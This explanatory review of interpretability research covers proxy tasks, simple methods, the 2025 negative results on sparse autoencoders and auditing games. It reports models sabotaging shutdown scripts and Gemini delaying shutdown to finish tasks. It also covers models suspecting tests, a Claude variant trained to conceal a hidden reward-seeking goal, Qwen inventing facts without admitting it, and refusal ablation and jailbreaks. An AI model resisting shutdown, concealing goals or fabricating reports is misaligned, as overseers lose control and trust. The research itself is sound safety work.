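The main objection to proxy tasks is Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. The DeepMind team raises this objection itself, and *Balancing rigor and utility*, a mostly favourable review of the team's framework, treats it as the main risk. Barez and colleagues call the difficulty the "proxy fidelity problem".

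A simple model shows how large the effect could be. Suppose that a method's score on a proxy task, $S$, is the sum of its real progress towards the North Star, $T$, and its fit to quirks of the task, $Q$. If the two are independent and normally distributed around zero, with variances $\sigma_T^2$ and $\sigma_Q^2$, the progress to expect from a method that scores $s$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[T \mid S = s] = \frac{\sigma_T^2}{\sigma_T^2 + \sigma_Q^2}\,s$$

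If methods vary as much in their fit to the quirks as in their real progress, a method that scores ten points above average has, on average, made only five points of real progress. Averaging scores over two tasks with unrelated quirks raises this to about 6.7. The team advises researchers to test on different data, look for ways the proxy could diverge from the goal, and replace the task when it does, which has a similar effect.

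In this model, improving the score still helps, but less than it seems to. In practice it may not help at all, as with the lie detector that catches only explicit admissions. Gao's stricter tests for explanations have the opposite weakness. A perfect score would mean a great deal, but no current method scores above zero.

#### The pragmatic trap

In *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, yogesh argues that the outside test will crowd out understanding. He describes two scoreboards, one for what researchers learn about a model and one for how much they improve a chosen metric. Researchers who work with internals need extra tools and computing power, and they compete against black-box methods that don't. Only projects that beat the baseline survive, whether or not they taught anyone anything. Eventually people recognise only improvement in the metric as progress.

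His example is natural language autoencoders, which Anthropic published in May 2026. Like the verbalizer Anthropic used on Claude Mythos Preview, they put activations into plain English. Anthropic acknowledged that nobody can tell which part of an activation produced a given statement, and that the description may include things the activation does not contain. In yogesh's view, the method therefore explains no mechanism and could mislead anyone who relies on it to monitor a model.

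The Sonnet audit partly supports this, since the steering worked even though Anthropic did not understand its mechanism. But yogesh gives no evidence that metrics have ended projects that would have produced understanding. Losing to a simple baseline is also useful information for someone who wants a safer model. The loss is misleading only if the understanding had value that the task did not measure.

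The DeepMind team replies that a proxy task can measure understanding, as the auditing game does, and that correctly predicting the effect of an intervention is also evidence of understanding. For instance, if a single direction controls refusal, ablating it should make a model comply with harmful requests, and it does.

The team also expects anyone who proposes a method to show that it beats the alternatives, and anyone who claims to understand a behaviour to make a prediction that could easily have failed. For example, while studying why models invent facts, Oscar Obeso and Javier Ferrando found autoencoder features that seemed to track whether the model knew anything about a person or thing. They predicted that steering with these features would change whether the model answered. Steering made the model invent answers to questions it had previously declined, or say "I don't know" to easy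 ones. Many directions could disrupt a model's answers, so this effect alone would have proved little, but the result was convincing because the search that found the features had made no reference to declining to answer.

This reply answers yogesh's claim that a researcher must choose between the two scoreboards. Reviewers and managers may still give a successful prediction less credit than a higher score.

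### Starting with the simplest method

Once researchers have a task, the DeepMind team recommends "method minimalism", which means first trying the simplest methods that could work and introducing more complicated ones only when these fail. The simple methods include prompting, reading the model's written reasoning, steering, probing and prefill attacks. Each additional part of a method brings another setting to tune and more places for bugs. What counts as simple depends on the laboratory, so attribution graphs are among the first things to try where they are already easy to generate.

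The team's example is its own study of why models resist being shut down, Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity*. Palisade Research had reported that some models sabotaged a shutdown script to finish their work, which raised the obvious fear that the models wanted to survive.

In the DeepMind version, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved maths problems and ran a command to get each new one. On the third request, it received a message that the next request would shut the machine down. If the model obeyed, it would lose the chance to submit its answers. The researchers counted any response other than immediately running the command as noncompliance, even if the model was only looking around. They ran each condition 1,000 times.

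| What the researchers told Gemini | Share of runs in which it complied |
|---|---|
| Nothing about shutdown in advance | 7% |
| A shutdown message may come, and it must comply | 84% |
| Obeying the shutdown takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace it | 100% |
| Original instructions, with the shutdown only after it has submitted its answers | 100% |

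The researchers got from the second row to the third by reading Gemini's reasoning. Whenever it failed to comply, it had written that it needed to finish its task or save its progress, which suggested the clearer instruction. Using the model's internals would have taken substantial resources for a model this large, and the researchers stopped because they had their answer. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied fully in the last three conditions, in 500 runs each.

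Zero failures in 1,000 runs is still consistent with a failure rate of up to about 0.3%, and the researchers did not claim that their wording would always work. Palisade's own clearer prompts had not removed the behaviour entirely, and they worked less well in DeepMind's version. Palisade's later paper, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, covers more than 100,000 trials on 13 models. Several models sometimes sabotaged the shutdown, and the wording and position of the instruction made a large difference. Both groups found that behaviour in this setting depends heavily on the prompt.

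Gemini may also have suspected that it was being tested. It raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the challenge in 33% of its failures without a warning and in 89% of its failures with one, though there were fewer of those. The researchers concluded that the setting was too noisy to measure any desire for self-preservation.

A commenter thought the investigators had answered the wrong question. Avoiding shutdown is useful for almost any goal, so a capable model will tend to work out that it should avoid it. The commenter wanted to know how strongly models follow this reasoning. Overriding it with a clear instruction in one case does not show that it is weak, and developers cannot write an instruction for every case. One investigator replied that wanting to finish the current task explained all the results, and that they were no evidence of a general drive to survive.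 The commenter answered that reasoning from the current task to avoiding shutdown was exactly the concern.

Both accept the results. Reading the reasoning and changing the prompt were enough to explain what Gemini did in this setting. But neither method shows how strong the underlying reasoning is or what it will become with more training, so a researcher who stops at the first method that works will not learn these things.

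### When a new method is justified

The DeepMind team supports developing new methods once researchers have chosen a well-motivated proxy task and shown that standard methods are not good enough for it. Researchers should then find out why those methods fail, design an improvement that addresses the cause, and compare it with the original methods. The team would welcome a complicated method produced by ambitious reverse engineering if it verifiably worked. It also supports building datasets and software once researchers have identified what is holding them back.

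Marks's obstacles help to identify good candidates for a new method in advance. If standard methods fail because nobody has tried hard enough, making them work is usually easier than inventing a new one. More effort will not help if the necessary data cannot exist or nobody can judge the answers. Finding that a standard method works on a new problem is also a contribution, since often nobody has tried it.

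#### The case for building methods first

This rule could stop the field from developing the tools it will need. To set a proxy task, researchers need a problem they can score and some idea of how to attempt it, so simple tools limit which questions they ask. If no existing tool can address a question, it gets no task, and nobody has a reason to build the tool. Work on sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms, could run into this problem if researchers had no way to tell reluctance from inability.

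The Sonnet audit can also support this side. Researchers could solve the problem quickly because steering vectors already existed, though nobody had developed them for that purpose. Potts gives other examples of general work that later became useful. In 2013 Zeiler and Fergus developed a way to see which parts of an image a network relied on, and used it to find a better image classifier. Causal abstraction, a theory of how to match a network's computation to a simpler algorithm, led to better steering.

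Marks himself starts with the tools interpretability has and looks for problems that suit them. He acknowledges that this is an odd way to proceed.

One section of the review by Sharkey and colleagues is titled "Current decomposition methods lack solid theoretical foundations". If that is right, a method may lose to a baseline because its underlying idea is wrong or because a good idea was badly implemented. The score does not show which, and a researcher who adjusts the method until the score improves may never find out.

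The DeepMind team agrees that something better than steering must exist for suppressing test awareness, but it doesn't know what that is, or any way to find it except trying things on proxy tasks. Its best evidence for this approach is that sparse autoencoders, the field's largest investment in a general method, did not beat a vector from one pair of prompts on this problem. This result is a strong reason to test general methods early, but a weaker reason not to develop them, because researchers have also used autoencoders to find things nobody had thought to look for.

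The disagreement matters most for future models that reason in lists of numbers instead of words. The DeepMind team would rather study these models once they exist, but its simplest and most successful method was reading what the model wrote. Someone who expects that method to stop working, and a replacement to take years, has reason to start on one now. They could use Marks's fair fight to test it on a small model whose written reasoning the researchers have agreed not to read.

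## The 2025 negative results on sparse autoencoders and what laboratories did next

In 2025 several groups set sparse autoencoders against simpler methods on tasks with known answers, and the autoencoders usually lost.

### What researchers expected by 2024

The first sparse autoencoders, trained on small language models in 2023, learned features for concepts such as DNA sequences and legal terminology. Within a year Anthropic had applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet and OpenAI to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind had released Gemma Scope, an open collection of autoencoders for its Gemma 2 models.

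A member of the DeepMind team later recalled the early hopes that autoencoders would find concepts nobody had thought to look for, represent each one crisply, and ideally break a model's activations down completely. Enumerative safety, the plan to list a model's features and check for dangerous ones, depends on that crispness and completeness. Nobody had a list of a model's true features to compare with, so developers mostly judged autoencoders by how accurately they reproduced activations and how well people or language models could label the features they learned.

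### Detecting harmful requests

In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, from Nanda's team at Google DeepMind, reported a test of sparse autoencoders on a practical task, detecting harmful requests even when a jailbreak disguises them, using the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. They expected a probe limited to a few interpretable autoencoder features to do better than an ordinary linear probe on data unlike the training set. They reasoned that an ordinary probe can use the whole activation and so can pick up accidental regularities in its training data, whereas the limited probe would have to rely on the concepts that matter.

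The 4,046 training examples combined harmful requests from one dataset with ordinary instructions from another. The researchers added jailbreaks to some harmful requests and put some requests inside harmless tasks, such as counting the words in a passage. The shifted test set had 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with jailbreaks and harmless tasks that the probes had not seen in training.

They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. The linear probe scored 1.0 on the training data and 0.999 on the shifted data. A probe that used a single autoencoder feature could not fit the training set. A probe that used about 20 features fit it and did well on new prompts of the same kind, but did distinctly worse on the shifted data, the opposite of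 what the researchers had predicted.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team suspected that its autoencoders for Gemma's chat model were at a disadvantage because they had been trained on web text formatted as user prompts rather than on real conversations. Further training on conversations closed about half the gap. The team then trained an ordinary linear probe on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations. On the shifted data, this probe's AUROC was 0.048 lower than that of a probe on the original activations, or 0.039 lower after the extra training. With the 0.048 drop, the probe ranked about one in 20 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts in the wrong order, compared with one in 1,000 for the probe on the original activations. Some of the information about harmful intent was therefore in the reconstruction error.

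Smith and colleagues could not determine why the sparse probes generalised badly. Harmful intent might not be a simple combination of a few concepts that the model uses, in which case even a perfect autoencoder would fail. The autoencoder might have missed some of the relevant concepts or learned them badly. It might also have learned the accidental cues as cleanly as the real ones, so that making the probe sparse did not favour the real ones. Better training could fix some of these problems but not all.

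The autoencoder did help the researchers clean the data. Among the features that best separated the two datasets, they found one for question marks, because the harmless set contained questions and the harmful set contained only instructions. They removed this and similar differences before the main comparison. The cleaned data also helped the linear probe, so the final scores understate the autoencoder's contribution.

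### Probing with poor data

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) covered a much wider range of tasks, with 113 yes-or-no classification problems such as whether a headline ran on the front page or whether an athlete plays basketball. The team used Gemma-2-9B and repeated the main experiments on Llama-3.1-8B.

For each task, they ran the model on the text, took the activations at the last token and passed them through an autoencoder. They ranked the features by how much their average activity differed between training examples labeled yes and those labeled no, then trained a classifier on the top 16 or 128. The baselines were five standard classifiers trained directly on the activations, including logistic regression and a small neural network.

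A researcher who tries many autoencoders and reports the best test score will find some that beat other methods by luck. To avoid this, Kantamneni and colleagues simulated a practitioner who picks the method that does best on validation data and only then looks at the test data. They ran the simulation with and without autoencoder probes among the available methods. With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner who had autoencoder probes chose one for 14 of the 113 tasks and did slightly worse on average. An extra method can lower the result because it may score best on the validation data by chance.

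They had expected autoencoders to help when data was poor, so they tested four such conditions:

- **Scarce data:** between 2 and 1,024 training examples.
- **Class imbalance:** between 5% and 95% of examples with the answer yes.
- **Label noise:** up to half of the training answers flipped.
- **Distribution shift:** eight tasks with altered test data, such as text in another language or cartoon characters in place of historical figures.

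Autoencoder probes gave no meaningful average improvement in the first three conditions, and they often did worse than logistic regression under distribution shift. In one of the shifted tasks, recognising the phrase "living room", a single feature scored 0.99 in English but only 0.64 when the researchers translated the prompts into French. The feature responded mainly to the English phrase and not at all to the French one, although a language model had labelled it "mentions of living rooms", which suggests it would respond to both.

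#### A win that disappeared

Anthropic's researchers reported in 2024 that autoencoder features slightly outperformed ordinary probes at detecting biology-related misuse. They used each feature's highest activity anywhere in the prompt instead of reading only the last token. Kantamneni and colleagues tried this on 60 of their datasets, and the autoencoders' share of wins rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. They then improved the baseline in a comparable way, using a probe that learns which tokens to attend to, and for both methods chose between reading the last token and reading all of them. The autoencoders' share fell to 8.7%.

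Much the same happened when researchers looked for errors in data. One feature seemed to detect ungrammatical sentences, and its results often differed from the labels in a well-known grammar dataset. By majority vote, three language models judged 25% of a sample of the labels to be wrong. On the mislabelled sentences, the feature was more accurate than logistic regression trained on the faulty labels. But logistic regression could also identify the bad labels, so the researchers did not need the autoencoder to find them.

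Kantamneni and colleagues called the study one data point, not a final judgment on autoencoders. They conceded that even knowing a model's true features might give a probe only a mild advantage.

### Steering against prompting

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested both whether a method can find a concept, as probing does, and whether it can make a model express that concept. It took 500 concepts from Gemma Scope's feature labels for each layer studied in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. In the second test, each method had to make the model work each concept into its answers to ordinary instructions. Methods that need labelled data learned from 144 generated examples per concept.

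A language model rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 for how well it expressed the concept ($C$), followed the instruction ($I$) and read as fluent English ($F$). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

$$\frac{3}{1/C + 1/I + 1/F}$$

An answer rated 2, 1 and 2 scores 1.5, and any zero makes the whole score zero. A method therefore cannot score well by steering so strongly toward a concept that the text becomes nonsense.

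| Method | Steering (0 to 2) | Detection (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting, with instructions written by a language model | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | 0.615 | not tested |
| ReFT-r1, a vector trained for both tasks | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference between average activations with and without the concept | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| Autoencoder feature, chosen by its existing label | 0.165 | 0.695 |
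| Autoencoder feature, chosen with labelled examples | 0.157 | 0.917 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |

Choosing the feature with labelled examples raised the detection score to 0.917, but a classifier that only counted words scored 0.914. The linear probe detected concepts about as well as any other method but was among the worst at steering. A commenter under the DeepMind post reported finding the same thing in 2023 and recommended using the difference between the two classes' average activations for both detection and steering.

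The concepts came from the autoencoders' labels, which might have favoured them, but Wu and colleagues thought the labels partly explained the autoencoders' poor results. The automated system that wrote the labels tends to describe individual words and miss broader ideas, so a feature could be useful for something its label did not mention.

#### A partial rebuttal

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) followed up on this in *Steering LLMs?* by replacing the automated labels with tags that users had put on Stack Exchange posts. They matched the tags to Gemma Scope features and kept the 50 best matches for each forum. Steering with these features scored about the same as AxBench's figure for LoRA on several forums, though still below prompting.

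The result shows that bad labels had hidden useful features. The comparison with LoRA is weaker because Jørgensen and Hansen took LoRA's score from AxBench, which used different concepts. Prompting scored higher on their simpler labels than on AxBench's, and fine-tuning might have too. They also selected the best-matching features, whereas a developer with a particular concept in mind may find that no feature fits it. They call prompting a somewhat unfair baseline, since developers train chat models to follow prompts. They describe feature steering as controlled damage to the model, which makes it more useful for research than for products.

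### Unlearning and the tasks autoencoders won

Unlearning means removing dangerous knowledge from a model without harming its other abilities. In *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) tried this on two small Gemma models, using questions about biological knowledge that could help someone make a weapon. Setting a biology feature to zero did not work, so they pushed it to negative values. Doing this to a single feature could remove the answers to some questions with minimal side effects outside biology. Suppressing several features removed more topics, but the side effects were at least as large as those of an existing fine-tuning technique. They concluded that autoencoders or the ways of intervening on them would have to improve before the approach could compete.

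Work on unlearning with sparse autoencoders has continued. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) defends a conditional version of clamping, and *Test-Time Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder* appeared in September 2026.

Autoencoders have outperformed other methods in some comparisons. Adam Karvonen and colleagues tried to stop a model from writing regular expressions, a compact notation for text patterns, using few labelled examples. Ablating autoencoder features worked better than the baselines they tried. Smith and colleagues thought the task suited autoencoders unusually well, because "is a regular expression" is a simple concept that an autoencoder probably learns easily. They also saw promise in using autoencoders for unlearning in image generators, auditing models, and suggesting hypotheses about labelled text.

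### The 2026 checks against random baselines

If sparse autoencoders had found a model's real features, the tests developers use to compare autoencoders should distinguish a trained one from a mostly random one. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested this in two ways.

They began with artificial data whose features they knew. They drew 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions and built each data point from about 20 of them. They then trained four kinds of autoencoder with exactly 3,200 entries and a target of 20 active at a time, a better match to the data than anyone can arrange in a real model. They measured reconstruction by explained variance:

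$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \mathbb{E}[x]\rVert^2}$$

Here $x$ is a data point and $\hat{x}$ is the autoencoder's copy. The score is 1 for a perfect copy and 0 for a copy no better than always guessing the average.

When all features were equally common, three of the four designs explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the 3,200 features. BatchTopK, for example, found 3. The fourth design, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of active entries for every input, found 99.9%. When some features were common and most were rare, as seems to happen in real models, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK found 43% of the features, and the others found 7% to 9%, almost all of them among the most common.

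This matters for safety because an auditor may be looking for something a model rarely represents. But the artificial data has 32 times as many features as dimensions, in random directions, and nobody knows whether real networks are like that. The result shows that an autoencoder can reconstruct data well without finding its features, but it does not measure what share of Claude's or Gemma's features an autoencoder finds.

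#### Partly random autoencoders on a real model

For the other test, Korznikov and colleagues trained autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B while keeping part of each one at or near its random starting values, then compared them with normally trained ones on the same evaluations. The version that came closest to the normally trained ones was "soft-frozen", meaning its dictionary vectors could move only a limited distance from their random starting directions.

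| Test | Normally trained | Soft-frozen |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| How well a language model's labels predict a feature's activity | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Classifying text with single features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact while leaving others alone | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The soft-frozen version was less random than its name suggests. Its vectors had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting directions. At the limit, a vector of length one has the form

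$$d = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,u$$

where $r$ is the random start and $u$ is any perpendicular direction that training selects. Gemma-2-2B has 2,304 dimensions, in which two random directions have a similarity of about 0.02. The vector $d$ can have a similarity of about 0.6 with a feature that the model uses, some 30 times as much. The encoder could also learn freely. So the soft-frozen results mainly show that the tests barely distinguish a blurred dictionary from a sharp one.

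With the dictionary vectors completely frozen, explained variance fell to 0.58 and the score for changing facts fell from over 0.7 to about 0.6, so these two tests detect some of what training adds. The single-feature classification test barely detected it. In one setting the frozen dictionary scored 0.70, the same as the trained one, probably because some of its tens of thousands of features will match any given concept by chance.

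Korznikov and colleagues describe their findings as a criticism of the tests, not of autoencoders. They propose that anyone with a new design show that it clearly beats the frozen versions. Smith and colleagues had already found another weakness in the tests. An autoencoder could carry most of the information in a few constantly active features and use thousands of others to mark particular pairs of words. Its average feature would be easy to label, but most of what it did would remain unexplained. They suggested weighting each feature's score by how often it is active.

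#### Interpretable features and useful ones

*Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the autoencoders with the most interpretable features are also the best for steering. The researchers trained 90 autoencoders on three models, scored their features for interpretability, and measured steering with AxBench's method. The rank correlation was 0.30, so in a random pair of these autoencoders, the more interpretable one steers better about 65% of the time.

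They then selected features by how much amplifying each one changed the model's next-token prediction. This raised steering scores by an average of 52.5% over the best earlier selection method. Among the selected features, the correlation between interpretability and steering scores fell to about zero. Making features more interpretable therefore does not necessarily make them better for controlling a model.

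### What the losses count against

In a comment on the DeepMind post, Marks separated two conclusions people could draw when a simple baseline does well. One is that the task was easier than they had thought, so an earlier success on it is weaker evidence for autoencoders. The other is that interpretability beats ordinary methods less often than they had thought, so the whole field is less important. For example, in an auditing game his group had run, searching the training data by meaning worked well for finding the planted flaw. Marks took this almost entirely as evidence against the need for interpretability. When Kantamneni and colleagues showed that linear probes could also find flaws in datasets, he thought this mostly shifted credit from one interpretability method to another.

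The same distinction helps sort the other results. In AxBench, prompting beat every method that changes activations, which counts against using internals for that task. A simple difference of averages also beat autoencoders, which counts against autoencoders in particular. DeepMind's linear probe won without anyone examining the direction it had learned, so by Marks's standard it was an ordinary method. The information lost in the autoencoder's copy was a flaw in the autoencoder.

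Marks thought the probing tests addressed a different hypothesis from the one DeepMind wanted to test, namely that classifiers generalise better when they depend on a few sensible concepts. Even a perfect autoencoder, with every feature clean and nothing missing, might not produce probes that generalise better. The DeepMind researcher who replied thought the size of the gap still mattered. He would have been content with autoencoders that came close, but such a clear loss suggested to him that they had failed to find the right concepts.

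Another commenter thought the test was biased towards linear probes. A linear probe trained on clean labels is close to the ideal tool for finding a concept that a person has already defined. An autoencoder is meant to find the model's own concepts, and the model's version of harmful intent may differ slightly from the benchmark's. The commenter suggested using the probes to predict the model's behaviour instead, such as whether it would refuse after reading part of a request. If autoencoders also did worse on that test, the benchmark's definition would be a less plausible explanation for their poor results.

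#### Whether better training would help

One defence of autoencoders is that the method is young. DeepMind closed half the gap with extra training on conversations, and better labels improved steering. Smith and colleagues found Matryoshka autoencoders encouraging. This newer design reduces absorption, which occurs when a general feature stops responding wherever a more specific one takes over.

But progress on the downstream tests has been slow. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight designs published between October 2023 and December 2024 and found a slight upward trend in probing performance that was not statistically significant. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a pilot on a small model in which a new design did slightly worse at probing than the standard one in all ten runs, by less than 0.007. These results make it hard to argue that autoencoders need only a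 little more work, though they do not rule out a better design.

#### Whether the tests chose the wrong tasks

Marks proposes that people use their understanding of the features by reading the labels, removing the features that reflect accidental cues, and keeping the rest. Kantamneni and colleagues tried something similar, with a language model as the judge. It improved results under distribution shift on two of three datasets, by 0.024 and 0.052, much less than the scores had dropped. The "living room" feature shows why, since its label was accurate but did not indicate that the feature would fail in French.

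Defenders also value autoencoders for discovery. A probe needs labelled examples of a concept, whereas an autoencoder can suggest concepts that nobody had in mind, as it did with the question marks. The DeepMind researcher agreed that most good applications were of this kind but was unsure whether they should be the field's central focus. Marks expected only about 35% of interpretability's value to come from finding unanticipated problems. He had never relied on autoencoders being complete, and thought that if interpretability would ever be useful, vague and approximate versions should be useful already. He accepted that people who had hoped for enumerative safety should change their minds substantially because of the results.

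#### How independent the results are

The negative results are not fully independent. Rajamanoharan and Conmy wrote the DeepMind post with Nanda and others. Rajamanoharan and Nanda also co-wrote the probing study, and Conmy co-wrote the unlearning study. The DeepMind team had little reason to want autoencoders to fail, since Rajamanoharan had helped invent one of the leading designs and several of the team had built Gemma Scope. But most of the tests also used Gemma Scope, so a flaw shared by its autoencoders would affect several of the results. AxBench came from a separate group at Stanford but also used Gemma Scope. Kantamneni and colleagues' replication on Llama is valuable because it used another team's autoencoders.

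### What the laboratories did next

#### Google DeepMind

Smith and colleagues announced in the same post that the team was lowering the priority of basic research on autoencoders. Besides the harmful-intent result, which they did not think would have justified this alone, they cited the work on probing, unlearning and steering, the known defects of autoencoders, and the shortage of convincing successes. If the method were a big step forward, they argued, it should not have been so hard to find a task on which it beat the baselines. They guessed that the field had put too much effort into autoencoders.

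The researchers still expected autoencoders to be useful for investigating puzzling behaviour. They wanted others to study why the method fails, instead of competing over reconstruction scores, and to find ways to train autoencoders with much less compute. They themselves planned to work on comparing versions of a model, studying model organisms of deception, and interpreting reasoning models.

In December 2025 DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2, a set of autoencoders and transcoders for its Gemma 3 models. This was consistent with the March decision, because the team had stopped treating better autoencoders as a research goal but had never claimed that outside researchers had no use for them.

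The negative results clearly caused the March decision, since the team gave them as its reasons. They also contributed to the broader turn to pragmatic interpretability that December, which had other reasons too, including short timelines and doubts about complete reverse engineering.

#### Anthropic

Anthropic published its attribution graphs in the same month as DeepMind's post, so the work on them was already finished. The graphs rely on transcoders, which are closely related to autoencoders, and Anthropic has continued to use learned features since. It used them in its 2025 audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to track which internal representations had grown during training, and again in 2026 on Claude Mythos Preview. One researcher in the discussion of DeepMind's results liked the graphs because Anthropic accepted that people might have to adjust the features by hand, which amounts to giving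 up the idea that a dictionary contains the model's true concepts.

In 2026 Anthropic also introduced tools that do not use a sparse dictionary, including natural language autoencoders and the J-lens. These tools came after the negative results, but the timing is weak evidence that the results prompted them. Gurnee and colleagues built the J-lens to find states that a model can report, which sparse autoencoders were not designed to do.

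#### OpenAI and Goodfire

OpenAI's clearest change was in Leo Gao's work. In 2024 he led the project that scaled autoencoders to GPT-4, and in November 2025 his group published its weight-sparse transformers, which are trained from the start to be easier to interpret. Gao argues that these models have less tangled neurons and small circuits that researchers can test, so his case for them does not depend on how well autoencoders perform as classifiers. OpenAI also continued to use autoencoders. In June 2025 its researchers used one to find features in GPT-4o associated with emergent misalignment.

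Goodfire, an interpretability company, released autoencoders for DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 in April 2025, a few weeks after the DeepMind post. Its researchers also developed stochastic parameter decomposition, which splits a network's weights into separate mechanisms. Work on splitting weights instead of activations began before 2025, so it is better described as a parallel line of research than as a reaction to the negative results.

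#### Academic groups

The effect on academic research is easier to trace because the papers directly address the negative results. Jørgensen and Hansen wrote in response to AxBench, and Korznikov and colleagues cite the downstream failures as their motivation. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) examines the tests themselves.

The 113 probing tasks that Kantamneni and colleagues assembled have become a standard test for new autoencoders. The study of decoder-preserving autoencoders used 113 labelled tasks, and *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (October 2026) compares designs partly on Kantamneni and colleagues' tasks.

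*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) bears on DeepMind's request for cheaper training. In one experiment on Pythia-160M, an autoencoder trained on 5 million tokens scored 0.719 when classifying text with single features, compared with 0.735 for a baseline trained on far more tokens. According to the paper's subtitle, however, similar performance does not guarantee that two autoencoders have learned the same features. This may not matter to a researcher who only wants a classifier, but one who wants a list of what a model represents would need to know which autoencoder's features to trust.

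## Searching for unknown features or testing a stated hypothesis

Most of the tasks on which simpler methods beat sparse autoencoders in 2025 began with an already named concept, such as harmful intent. Many researchers had instead wanted autoencoders for unsupervised discovery, which means learning what a model represents without deciding in advance what to look for. In this approach, researchers collect activations, let an algorithm find structure in them, and then work out what the structure means. In hypothesis-driven work, they first name a concept, then build a dataset of examples with and without it and test whether the model represents or uses it.

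Both approaches are older than today's language models. According to Barez and colleagues, Jeffrey Elman looked in 1991 for the main directions of variation in a small network's hidden states as it read sentences word by word. In 2015 Andrej Karpathy and others inspected neurons one at a time and found some that tracked quotation marks, brackets and line length. The computational linguists who took up probing soon afterwards worked from hypotheses, choosing a property, such as sentence length, before looking for it.

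### One question asked both ways

Suppose a researcher wants to find out whether a model's activations represent that it lacks a fact. To test this as a hypothesis, she could write questions about real and invented people, train a probe on the activations to distinguish the two, and try it on new questions. She would also have to intervene on the model, because the probe might be detecting only that invented names look odd.

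Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, came closer to an open search. They gave Qwen3-8B, a small open model, clerical tasks that it could not complete because a necessary tool did not work. They kept the cases in which Qwen invented a fact or status without admitting it. Without being asked about honesty, a second model then described in English an activation from the invented passage. Some descriptions contained phrases such as "mock license records".

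The probe would answer her question more clearly, but she might learn something from the description that she had not thought to ask about, such as that Qwen represented the records as a mock-up. The approaches are hard to separate, though, since Bazzani and Mossing had a language model check the descriptions for signs that Qwen knew it was being untruthful. Their results varied so much between training runs that they did not use this test to compare tools.

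### What each side assumes

People who favor searching for unknown features argue mainly that nobody can write a dataset for a danger nobody has imagined. A search will find such a danger only if the model represents it in a form the method can detect and someone notices it among thousands of harmless findings.

Early versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) used a model to describe Claude's activations in these conversations. The descriptions mentioned Russian long before Claude wrote any, as though Claude had inferred that the user was really a Russian speaker. The researchers guessed that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply left in the original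 language, and they later found such examples. They doubt they could have thought of a question that would have led them to this cause.

Supporters of testing stated hypotheses can reply that most of the dangers that worry safety researchers already have names, such as deception and sabotage. A search without a target tends to return features that are common and easy to label. In Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data, for example, most autoencoder designs found fewer than a tenth of the true features, and nearly all the features they found were common ones. Testing a stated hypothesis can also show that it is wrong, whereas researchers can always find something interesting in a long list of features.

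Some problems suit neither approach. Marks gives the example of a model that might tell people either what it believes or what it thinks they believe. Both behaviours produce the same answers whenever those beliefs match, and nobody can collect labelled examples where the beliefs differ on questions that people cannot answer.

### The auditing game of March 2025

In March 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic reported an auditing game in which four blinded teams investigated a variant of Claude 3.5 Haiku. Marks's group had trained it to do whatever it believed reward models would score highly. Reward models score answers during training, in place of human judges.

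Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe how Marks's group planted this goal. The group added invented documents about a nonexistent paper, attributed to Oxford researchers, to the model's pretraining text. The paper listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly shared, from liking recipes with chocolate to disliking advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of them with users and to conceal this. An investigator might therefore notice odd recipes without discovering why the model wrote them.

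Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) report in *AuditBench* that three of the four teams found the hidden goal. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues add that access to the training data was crucial to success in this game and in a later automated version.

Sparse autoencoders were among the tools that helped, and researchers found features for the biases of reward models. Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic gave the same investigation to software agents. The agents could succeed with an autoencoder trained on the same data as the model, but failed with one whose training data left out the invented documents. The features were there because the autoencoder had been trained on those documents. An autoencoder might therefore be an elaborate way to search the training data. It might also miss a concept that is rare in its training data, or one that a model pieces together from many documents.

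Semantic search, the baseline that Marks said did well in his group's game, does the same job more directly. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran agents on the same model in 2026, those that could search only the pretraining text often searched for "reward model" and found the Oxford documents almost immediately. Agents that could search all the training data did worse. They assumed the fault came from the later stages of training and searched mainly there.

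Searching the data thus depended on a hypothesis about where to look. It also worked because the documents contained a plain description of the cause. There might be no such document for a flaw that arises on its own, and outside auditors usually cannot see a developer's training data.

### Later games and benchmarks

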